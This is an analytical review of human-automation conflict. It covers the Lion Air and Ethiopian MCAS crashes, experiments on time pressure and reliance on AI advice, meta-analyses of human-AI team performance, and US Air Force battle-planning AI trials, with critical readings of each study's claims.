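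Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018 with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side, which read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian accident investigators, a workshop had calibrated the sensor wrongly and mechanics had fitted it the day before. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automatic system that relied on this sensor, began trimming the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up. This happened more than 20 times over about six minutes. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, so each round left the nose trimmed further down. The aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

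The conflict on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took a different course. The aircraft left Addis Ababa at 8:38 on 10 March 2019, and one sensor soon began giving a false reading of about 75 degrees. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report gives the following local times:

- **8:40:00:** MCAS trims the nose down for nine seconds, and the pilots partly reverse it.
- **8:40:20:** MCAS trims down again, and the pilots again trim up.
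- **8:40:35:** The first officer calls for the cut-out switches, which disconnect the electric trim. The next MCAS command has no effect.
- **8:41:46:** The captain asks about the trim. The first officer tries to turn the stabiliser by hand and reports that it isn't working.
- **8:43:11:** The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots, so the electric trim must have been on again.
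- **8:43:20:** MCAS trims the nose down for about five seconds, and the aircraft dives.

All 157 people on board died. The cut-out switches had kept the machine from moving the stabiliser for more than two minutes, but they also disconnected the pilots' own trim switches, which were the easiest way to reverse what the machine had done. The aircraft was also flying so fast that the load on the stabiliser was probably too great for the pilots to move it by hand.

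### Sensor, ignorance or distrust?

A false sensor reading set off both conflicts, and MCAS would probably have stayed inactive without it. But the false reading doesn't explain why the software kept going. Twenty corrections in six minutes were strong evidence that something was wrong, yet the software's restart rule handled each one as a short interruption. This was in effect a form of machine doubt, because the rule gave almost no weight to the pilot's repeated disagreement.

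The Lion Air crew's ignorance of the system they were opposing also mattered. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The previous evening, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. Nobody had told them about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. On that flight, knowing how to stop the trim was enough, even without knowing why it was moving, though a third pilot in the cockpit may have had more attention to spare.

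Lack of knowledge explains less about the Ethiopian accident, because Boeing had by then warned airlines that a false reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and the crew used the switches the warning recommended. US and French investigators later criticised the final Ethiopian report for giving too little attention to the crew's actions, including their control of the aircraft's speed. How much the design and the crew's performance each contributed remains disputed.

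Distrust adds little to either explanation. The pilots opposed a command that was wrong, and losing confidence in the trim system earlier would have helped the Lion Air crew. If anything, Boeing had trusted one sensor too much.

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, Boeing changed the software in three ways. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the sensors detect a high nose angle, which ends the alternation between its trim and the pilots' corrections. Its trim is also limited so that pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column. Pilots also had to complete new simulator training.

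With these changes, MCAS no longer needs information about why a pilot is counteracting it, and a pilot who doesn't understand MCAS can still overpower it. However, the aircraft loses the function whenever the sensors disagree, even if one correctly measures a high nose angle. Boeing and the regulator accepted this because a pilot can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS, which would not be true of every automatic system.

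### What a conflict does to attention

An operator who understood the situation could often end a conflict by no longer opposing the machine, but experiments in France suggest that the conflict itself makes this harder. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report that conflict with automation led operators to persevere with their original goal. They also experienced attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one part of the task that they miss important information elsewhere.

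Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, studied conflicts between operators at a ground station and the robot vehicle they supervised. While the operator was trying to identify a target, the robot's battery ran low and it began returning to base by itself. An operator who had missed the battery warning saw only the robot driving away from the target, and tried to steer it back. The study used physiological measurements as well as operators' decisions. Eye tracking is useful because it can show a narrowing of attention that the operator doesn't notice or report.

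The robot was right to turn back, so the operator was wrong to persist. But the operator's goal had been sensible a minute earlier, and nothing on the part of the screen they were watching showed that this had changed. More trust in the robot might have helped, but so would noticing the battery warning, so the experiments don't show that distrust caused the conflict.

Dehais's group also tested a remedy with a real vehicle. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* describes "cognitive countermeasures", which remove information from the display to help the operator stop focusing on it. For example, an assistant might briefly hide the video of the target and show the battery warning in its place. The countermeasures appeared to reduce excessive focus, and operators who had them made appropriate decisions.

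Unlike a conventional alarm, which adds something to a display the operator may already be ignoring, this method removes what the operator is looking at. It also shows the operator why the machine is acting, an explanation that was missing in the accidents. But the designer must be confident that the hidden information is less important than the warning. Blanking a pilot's instruments because of a false sensor reading could make a conflict much worse.

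### Tool or partner?

Showing the machine's reason may not settle every disagreement. Matthews and colleagues propose that the kind of conflict depends on how the person pictures the machine. Someone who sees it as an advanced tool will tend to treat a disagreement as a technical question about which data or method is better. If they see it as a humanlike partner, they may speculate about its motives and come to view it as unhelpful, disloyal or intent on taking over their role.

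The two kinds of conflict would need different remedies. If the operator sees the leak detector as a tool, the detector could show how much weight it gave to pressure and to gas concentration. The operator could compare this with their own judgement and perhaps settle on a weighting between the detector's and their own. That would help less if the operator thought the detector was trying to replace them. According to the theory, the operator would then also need to believe that the machine was acting in good faith, which Matthews and colleagues call relationship-based trust.

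Some earlier findings fit parts of the theory. When people rated their trust in robots across 20 security scenarios, their trust in physical measurements, such as chemical traces, was distinct from, but correlated with, their trust in psychological judgements, such as whether somebody looked aggressive. In an air traffic control simulation, people accepted advice more readily from artificial agents that seemed more human and had a lower rank. Neither result shows that a person's picture of the machine determines the kind of conflict they have with it.

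In the most relevant experiment that Matthews and colleagues describe, participants judged urban scenes for threats alongside a robot that disagreed with them most of the time. Some could ask the robot to justify its view in a scripted dialogue, and some also heard its "inner speech", a spoken account of how it reached its conclusion. Others received only a single message explaining its workings or a statement of its good intentions. Dialogue and inner speech both harmed the collaboration, although the researchers had expected them to increase trust and willingness to compromise.

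Matthews and colleagues suggest that speech made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, and that participants who saw it as a tool could more easily forgive its disagreement. This explanation fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because they proposed it to account for a surprising result. Participants may instead have found the scripted arguments unconvincing. In other studies, with physical robots and little conflict, inner speech had positive effects.

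They call their theory preliminary and say that evidence is lacking on how picturing a machine as humanlike affects reasoning and conflict. Researchers also have no standard scale that separates trust in a machine's performance from trust in its intentions. They could test the theory directly by giving two groups the same machine with the same errors, describing it to one group as a tool and to the other as a teammate, and recording how people explain each disagreement. They would also need to record how long each disagreement lasts to learn whether the description affects stalls.

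The theory is probably little help in a conflict like the one on Lion Air flight 610, where the software could resume five seconds after each correction and there was no time for dialogue. It may be more useful for machines that can give reasons for their actions. A talking assistant that does so could end a disagreement sooner, but it could also prolong it and use up the time left to act.

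## Does time pressure cause stalling or hasty acceptance?

An operator who is short of time might accept a machine's answer without checking it, or might hesitate until the deadline has passed. Both predictions follow from a standard account of decision-making, in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold. A deadline makes them settle for a lower threshold, so they answer sooner but make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

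Experiments on face matching, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person, give an idea of how much time limits affect accuracy. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites one in which people were right about 60% of the time after seeing the faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time after 2 seconds or with no limit. In other experiments it cites, people did better with 8 or 30 seconds than with 2. How soon extra time stops helping seems to depend on the task.

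### One threshold, two predictions

In a simplified version of the pipeline example, a leak and a healthy pipe start out equally likely. The operator glances repeatedly at the pressure curves, and each glance independently points to the right answer 60% of the time. The operator settles on an answer when the glances for it outnumber those for the other by a set margin.

| Margin the operator requires | Chance of a right answer | Average number of glances |
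|---|---|---|
| 5 glances | 88% | 19 |
| 3 glances | 77% | 8 |

An operator who accepts a margin of 3 instead of 5 decides in less than half the time but is 11 percentage points less accurate.

Suppose a detector sounds before the operator has looked at anything, and it is right 77% of the time. Its alarm is as strong a piece of evidence as a margin of three glances. An unhurried operator, who requires a margin of five, keeps looking and ends up rejecting about 57% of false alarms. A hurried operator, who requires a margin of three, already has enough evidence and shuts the line at once, so every false alarm leads to a shutdown. This is hasty acceptance, but it isn't necessarily careless, because without the detector the hurried operator would have needed eight glances to be right equally often.

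The alarm may also come late. Suppose the hurried operator has already looked several times and "no leak" is ahead by two glances, so one more glance favoring "no leak" would settle the matter. The alarm then counts as three glances for "leak", which puts "leak" ahead by one. If the pipe is healthy, the operator now needs about eight more glances on average, up from about four before the alarm. With five seconds left and one glance per second, the chance of deciding in time falls from 82% to 37%.

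Distrusting the alarm can slow a decision or speed it up, depending on when the alarm sounds. An operator who gives it only as much weight as one glance loses time if it sounds first, because they need about six more glances to confirm a real leak. If it sounds last and contradicts what they have seen, the same operator decides sooner than one who gives it full weight, because it lowers their confidence less.

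In the model, the operator's threshold stays fixed until the deadline. Real operators can lower it further as time runs out and guess in the last second. A decision stalls only if something stops them from guessing, such as fear of blame or a rule that requires agreement.

### A fast adviser and a slow one

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared early advice with late advice. The researchers analysed data from 17 people who viewed a dim landscape through a virtual-reality headset, as if from a drone. When an object came into view, an aiming mark appeared over it, and the participant had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". An AI advised them by colouring the mark red for a target or blue for a non-target. The mark turned white in the last half-second as a warning. If a participant answered after the 2.5 seconds, the researchers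 classed the trial as a miss.

The fast AI gave its verdict immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the slow AI took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. The researchers also simulated teams by combining the individual answers of every possible group of eight operators.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Operators' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
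| Accuracy of eight-person teams when the AI was wrong | 74% | 100% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the fast AI caused "blind compliance", while the slow AI caused conflict and hesitation because operators had already formed their own view. This matches the two predictions, but the data support it less firmly than the paper's wording suggests.

"Blind compliance" is too strong a term, because the operators still answered correctly 50.2% of the time when the AI was wrong. With only two possible answers, an operator who always copied the AI would have got every one of those cases wrong.

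The evidence for hesitation is weaker still. The paper does not report the share of misses, which would be the most direct measure of stalling in this experiment, or the operators' response times. If the accuracy figures count misses as errors, some of the 38.9% of failures with the slow AI could be cases where people recognised the object but answered too late, though there may have been hardly any. One indirect sign of slower decisions is that a program reading the operators' brain signals worked best on very quick responses with the fast AI, and on a wider range that included slower ones with the slow AI.

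The team result is also hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues attribute the recovery to 100% to the operators' errors being less alike with the slow AI, but something else must have helped. Even if the errors were completely independent, a simple majority vote among eight people who are each right 61.1% of the time would be right only about 73% of the time. The teams weighted answers by response time, which may have separated right answers from wrong ones. Another possibility is that a miss counted as an error for an individual but not as a vote in a team.

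The paper's more than 11.7 million simulated decisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 17 people, who never worked together. With three blocks of 50 trials per AI, a 90% reliable adviser gives each operator wrong advice only about 15 times.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of speed, because the slow AI was also more reliable. Greater reliability probably doesn't explain why operators resisted the slow AI's mistakes better, since it should have encouraged them to follow its advice and so made its mistakes more harmful. A simpler explanation is that some operators pressed the button before the slow advice appeared, and so avoided its errors without having to disagree with it. Not all of them can have done this, since the operators did 29 percentage points better when the slow AI was right than when it was wrong.

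It is not entirely clear which trials the results cover. According to one part of the methods section, all blocks took place in dim light; according to another, blocks alternated between low and high workload. The participants' number, sex and average age are the same as in an earlier paper on this drone task, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*. In that paper, operators in dim light averaged 43.5% when the AI misled them. The two papers may therefore not be independent evidence. The claim that the findings "mathematically demonstrate that AI timing dictates the mechanism of team failure" goes well beyond what the experiment can support. Immediate wrong advice may do more harm than late wrong advice, but nobody yet knows how many decisions the late advice delayed past the deadline.

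### A partner at human speed

A machine's pace also matters when it works alongside a person instead of advising them. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) studied this with a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players prepare and deliver onion soup under time pressure. The final samples were 62 pairs of people, 91 people who played with an AI at its full speed, and 85 who played with the same AI slowed to human pace. The full-speed AI acted on every frame. To slow it, the researchers drew the gaps between its actions from the recorded play of the human pairs. Everyone played 20 rounds and earned a bonus for each soup their team delivered.

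Roessling and colleagues compared mixed teams of one person and one AI with pairs of people and pairs of AIs. They divided the number of deliveries the mixed teams made by the number the better comparison group made, so a score above 1 would mean that the mixed teams beat both groups. The mixed teams scored 0.13 with the full-speed AI and 0.75 with the slowed one.

The paper states that matching the AI's pace to people's did not improve overall team performance. Even with the slowed AI, mixed teams delivered significantly fewer soups than pairs of people. The almost sixfold difference does not mean that slowing the AI made the teams almost six times as productive, because the standard of comparison fell too. Pairs of AIs lost their advantage over pairs of people when both AIs slowed down. The paper does not give the average number of deliveries.

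The division of work changed more clearly. When paired with the full-speed AI, people did more of every job the researchers counted than the AI did. The slowed AI concentrated on putting onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and delivering. A measure of how evenly the two contributed rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

The full-speed AI may have worked poorly with people mainly because of how it was trained, rather than because they struggled to keep up. It had learned the game with partners that acted as often as it did, so it had no practice with partners who moved as rarely as humans do. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training an AI with partners of many speeds. The AI might then coordinate better without slowing down, which would matter in a real emergency.

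The study suggests that a person and a machine can work badly together simply because their timing doesn't fit. It did not measure trust or count how often one player waited for the other.

### Whose answer comes first

Most experiments on time pressure vary the person's deadline, not the machine's speed, and many find that people rely on the machine more when they have less time. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust". *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found in a comparison of 28 people that the average weight they gave the advice rose modestly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. Giving advice more weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since it helps when the advice is right.

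In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants could accept or reject an automated recommendation. They detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision instead of 25.

The order in which the person and the machine answer seems to matter a good deal. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people solve logic puzzles to choose a medicine for a sick alien. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The AI chose the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20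 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. The score below gives half a point for an inferior medicine, and over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

| Arrangement | Score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Over-reliance, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | Not applicable |
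| AI answers first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Person answers first | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

The timers increased over-reliance most when the AI answered first. Swaroop and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it. People short of time may stop adjusting too early. Similarly, the hurried pipeline operator hears the alarm first and then has no reason to look further.

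Hasty acceptance was still a fairly good trade of accuracy for speed in this experiment. When the AI answered first, the timers cut the time per puzzle by almost half, while the score fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people who had no AI. The trade would be worse with a less reliable AI, or if choosing the wrong medicine did more harm than choosing slowly.

The timers could not cause a stall, because people could still answer after the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle ran out. At that point the display turned red and counted into negative numbers. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes. When the AI answered first, over-reliance was not significantly higher with the timers on, apparently because people who had worked under the timers kept up the faster pace once the timers were off. An operator who has just been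 through an emergency might likewise keep accepting alarms quickly when there is time to check them.

If a person answers before seeing the AI's suggestion, a tight deadline can make them less likely to follow it. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had to study a problem and the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants generally stuck to their initial answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. Less time to study the problem did not consistently make them rely on the AI more.

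These results suggest that time pressure favours whichever answer is already in place. People tend to accept the machine's answer if it comes first, and to keep their own if they have already answered. Keeping their own answer is quick, so it does not look like hesitation, but under a consent rule it can still block an action that the evidence supports. For example, an operator who has seen nothing wrong and has three seconds to reconsider may leave the valve open.

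A luggage-screening experiment gives a reason to ask for the person's assessment before showing the machine's advice. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people search X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter limit led to worse decisions, and an automated aid reduced this harm only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. However, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone, so asking the person first did not ensure that they used the aid well.

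### Hurry and the fear of a mistake

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared the pressure of a deadline with the pressure of losing money. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time.

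Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and on some reviews they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the timed condition, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The deadline made people rush more than they needed to. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 without a limit, and left a third of the permitted time unused. Their accuracy fell slightly. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

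In Haduong and Smith's study, when the AI came with a written explanation, time pressure made people less likely to reject its wrong advice, but also less likely to adopt its correct advice. Haduong and Smith conclude that the deadline made participants rely more heavily on the AI, but if participants had simply followed it more often, they would have adopted more of its correct advice. It looks more as if they became worse at telling good advice from bad.

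The threat of losing money slowed people down. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, yet their overall accuracy hardly changed. No one faced a deadline and a fine at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether the extra caution would have made decisions late. It is still the clearest evidence in these studies that pressure can produce hesitation, but the pressure came from the threat of a fine rather than a shortage of time.

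Unlike Cao and colleagues' participants, these participants did not keep their own answers under time pressure, even though both groups answered before the AI did. A likely reason is that people who are almost guessing have little confidence in their first answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* gives this weak support, since people who were more confident before they saw the advice relied on it slightly less.

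In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, some of which would endanger civilians. They had either 4 or 15 seconds, and if they didn't answer in time, the next case began. In some blocks, an AI made a recommendation after they had reviewed the details.

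Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to increase over-reliance, but they report no effect of it on how often people attacked. That is a weak measure of over-reliance, because it doesn't show how often people followed bad advice. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had 4 seconds than when they had 15, with average ratings of 70.8 and 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. As with the virtual-reality experiment, the paper does not report how many cases went unanswered. Those cases would have been stalls, though perhaps caused by a moral dilemma rather than distrust.

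### When to expect each

The evidence is much stronger for hasty acceptance than for stalling, but this is partly because of how researchers designed the experiments. Participants could answer Swaroop's puzzles at any time. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, participants who answered late lost a bonus, but their answers still counted as decisions. The two experiments with a firm cut-off could have measured stalls directly, but neither paper reports how many there were.

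Acceptance seems most likely if the machine answers before the person has formed a view and the person has little time or ability to check. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller (2009), in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better. A short deadline can therefore reduce the harm from distrusting a reliable machine.

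Hesitation is more likely if the person has already seen evidence against the machine's answer and a mistake would be worse for them than a delay. The first condition rests mainly on the threshold model, because Baker's experiment is consistent with it but did not measure delay. Haduong and Smith's results with fines support the second, but only for decisions without a deadline.

Both conditions could easily hold in the pipeline's control room. An operator who has been studying reassuring pressure curves hears the alarm late, and expects a reprimand for a needless shutdown but none for an unanswered request. A shorter deadline would probably not help much, because the operator expects no reprimand for missing it. If managers penalised late answers as heavily as wrong ones, the operator would have a reason to decide in time, but would also be more tempted to approve whatever the software proposed.

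## How well do human-machine teams decide, and does mutual trust help?

If an operator approves whatever the software proposes, the pair decides no better than the software alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments that compared a human-AI team with both the person alone and the AI alone. They found 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023, which described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which puts results from different tasks on one scale.

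On average, the human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever member did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is demanding because a plant manager often won't know in advance whether the operator or the software is the better judge.

The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Teams scored 0.27 below their better member on these tasks. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they scored 0.19 above their better member, but this figure is based on only 34 effect sizes, and the true one may be zero. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Deciding whether to close a valve is a decision task, so the 0.27 loss is the figure that applies.

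### When the machine is the better judge

Which member was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, teams beat both members by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, teams fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. The person had the final say in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on an AI.

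In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and teams reached 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone reached 81% and teams 90%. Someone picking at random between their own answer and the AI's could not expect to beat the more accurate of the two. The bird teams did beat it, so people must have had some idea of who was right when they and the AI disagreed. The hotel result is what we would expect if people took the AI's answer 78% of the time with no idea of who was right.

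When a person chooses between their own answer and a better AI's, the team can do worse than the AI alone only if the person overrides the AI when it is right. Following the AI when it is wrong doesn't put the team behind, because the AI alone would have made the same mistake. In experiments of this form, a team doing worse than a better AI is therefore a sign of under-reliance. Distrust may be the cause, but people who overrate their own knowledge also override good advice, as Moehring's fact-checkers did.

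In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature, screen it and extract the numbers. The new review covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Teams scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allowed a comparison with the better member, and there the teams scored 0.35 lower. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Newer AI has therefore not removed the shortfall, but the two reviews' margins of error overlap too much to show that it has grown.

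The automated method could have introduced errors, though small checks were reassuring. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked samples of the same size. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data.

In the new review, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the earlier review found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as exploratory. They also excluded rule-based aids and simple classifiers, so the review offers little evidence about ordinary alarms. Because they put completion time and accuracy on the same scale, the average doesn't measure how often a good decision came too late.

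### Peers who cannot block each other

An experiment at the University of Essex comes closer to mutual trust, because people and AI agents decided as peers. Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, ran two studies of 20 people each. Participants had 30 units of resources to contain an imaginary pandemic in three to ten cities, which appeared one at a time, and they didn't know how many were still to come. For each city, the person and the AI each chose one of two amounts and rated their confidence, and the more confident choice became the team's. Neither member could hold up the other under this rule, so distrust could make a decision worse but not stall it.

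In the first study, people alone made the best choice about 60% of the time, the AI 65%, and teams about 80%. When the AI gave confidence ratings ten percentage points higher, the teams performed no differently, though the human partners gradually became more confident too.

The second study introduced a "humanised" AI, which imitated the choices of the people in the first. Participants trusted it more than the original AI, with median ratings of 75% and 65%, yet teams did better with the original. Teams with the humanised AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

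The rule that combined the choices did not use trust directly. A team gained if its members were more confident when they were right, and the original AI had an unusual advantage because the researchers calculated its confidence partly from whether its choice was the best one. Making the best choice added 0.4 to its confidence rating, before a deduction for a simulated response time. A real machine wouldn't have that information, so the 80% is probably too optimistic.

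Nijjar and colleagues call their results preliminary. The study can't show that trust made the teams worse, because the researchers measured trust in the two AIs only after people had played with both, and the AIs also behaved differently. But it does show that people can trust one partner more and still decide better with another.

### Two agents with incompatible models

A person advised by two machines may have to work out why they disagree. Narayanan and Feigh studied this at Georgia Tech in a 2025 online experiment with 80 people in four groups of 20, reported in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*. Participants placed food and a generator on the map of a storm-struck city, with one AI agent advising on each. Both agents also condensed the same data on flooding and no-go areas into a summary map.

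For half of the participants, the two machine agents had compatible models of each other, so their summary maps were identical. For the other half, the agents' models of each other were incompatible, so the maps could conflict. Half of the participants in each condition also received an explanation of the agents' errors and how their maps could differ.

Participants who got the explanation decided faster, opened fewer sources of information and agreed with the agents more often. But when the maps conflicted, they made worse decisions on average than those without one. Narayanan and Feigh attribute this to greater vigilance among the people who had to work out the conflict themselves. The participants with an explanation improved over the 12 tasks, so they might have overtaken the others in a longer experiment. However, the difference in improvement between the groups was small compared with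 the uncertainty.

In Narayanan and Feigh's study, the explanation seems to have made people more willing to accept advice but no better at judging which advice to accept. The agents were right half the time, and the explanation did not change the total number of times people accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. If people accept more advice and this total stays the same, the extra advice they accept must be wrong about as often as it is right. Narayanan and Feigh conclude that the explanation increased acceptance without causing blind compliance, but their measurements support a weaker conclusion.

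It is also hard to say how much harm the agents' conflict did. One map was correct when the two conflicted, but when the agents had compatible models, both maps were wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks, leaving participants without a correct summary. A disagreement between machines can therefore be useful to a person who has time to investigate it. Narayanan and Feigh measured decision time but do not report a deadline, so they could not show when investigating would take too long.

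### Muting a teammate

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied whether people would let an AI act before seeing its answer. They held 24 quiz matches with 16 AI agents and 23 experienced trivia players, who formed nine teams. In one part of each match, the first player or agent to buzz answered for the whole team, and a wrong answer shut the team out of the question. Players could mute an AI teammate in advance, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. This part produced 387 delegation decisions.

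Muting lets a person who doubts a machine block it before it acts. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active. The exception was a strong team that muted too much. In hindsight, 73% of the mutings came too late and 18% too early, so teams more often left a poor AI active too long than muted a useful one too soon.

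In the other part, players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI agents, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing the better of the two AI answers on every question, with hindsight, would have been right 77.6% of the time.

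These teams did better than their members, unlike the average team in the two reviews. One likely reason is that the question writers aimed for topics on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. The comparison also somewhat favours the teams, because the players had a second chance to discuss each question, which might explain some of the improvement even without the AI. Still, when the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at the start and 75% later on, which suggests that their trust became better calibrated with practice.

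Players rarely misjudged when to rely on the AI. They failed to adopt an available correct answer in 3.9% of cases where their own was wrong, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of cases where their own was right. Gor and colleagues revised these figures to 3.7% and 1.5% in the published version.

The under-reliance rate was much higher when one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one (64.5% in the preprint, 60.7% in the published version). Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the preprint's figure comes from only 31 cases, and the players' behaviour may have been sensible. Judging by the preprint's counts, there were at least 183 cases in which the players were right and only one AI agreed with them, so an answer that one AI confirmed was usually worth keeping.

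Gor and colleagues also report that when people and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was near chance as a guide. Their detailed breakdown gives this finding little support. Among 307 choices in which the players couldn't follow an answer that both AIs gave, they relied on confidence in only about 11, and were right in about six. Even if confidence were a reliable guide 75% of the time, players would be right in six or fewer of 11 choices in about one in nine such samples. The confidence scores may well have been poor, but 11 choices are too few to show it. The count is also somewhat uncertain because an author inferred the players' reasons from video recordings.

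### Were the Air Force's plans ready to use?

The US Air Force reports much larger gains from AI. In autumn 2025, its DASH 3 experiment tested software that generates battle plans, with military personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to the Air Force's own account on DVIDS, a military media site, the software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. It also says 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's plans.

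The comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance under difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company behind the 97% result had also reorganised the briefing data so its software could use it, and the one-minute figure apparently excludes that work. Generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

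The Air Force's account doesn't include how long it took to check the software's plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of them as "about 80% solutions" and a starting point to build on, so people evidently still had work to do. The account also includes no measurements of trust, so her comments are the main evidence for the Air Force's claim that trust rose during the experiment.

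An earlier experiment in the series, DASH 2, shows why checking matters. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. But not all of the software's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An Air Force release from Air University nevertheless says the software was about as accurate as people.

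Checking all ten plans for more than 96 seconds each would have taken longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write theirs. With software as good as the best in DASH 3, someone would usually need to check only one plan, so the software would still be well ahead even if that check took several minutes. People's plans need checking too, especially if fewer than half are viable. So the software probably saves time, but a commander cannot tell from the ratio of 19 minutes to one how much sooner a usable decision would arrive.

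### What nobody has tested

None of these four studies varied doubt on both sides, and none reports how many decisions missed a deadline.

| Study | Person's doubt | Machine doubt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijjar and colleagues | Measured after people had played with both AIs | The researchers varied the AI's confidence in its own choices | No deadline reported |
| Narayanan and Feigh | Half of the participants received an explanation of the agents' errors | The researchers varied the fit between the two agents, not their doubt about the person | Decision time measured, no deadline reported |
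| Gor and colleagues | Observed when players muted an AI or rejected its answer | No rule for discounting the players reported | Timing of buzzes recorded, no missed deadlines reported |
| DASH 3 | Participants' comments | Not reported | Time to produce plans, no missed deadlines reported |

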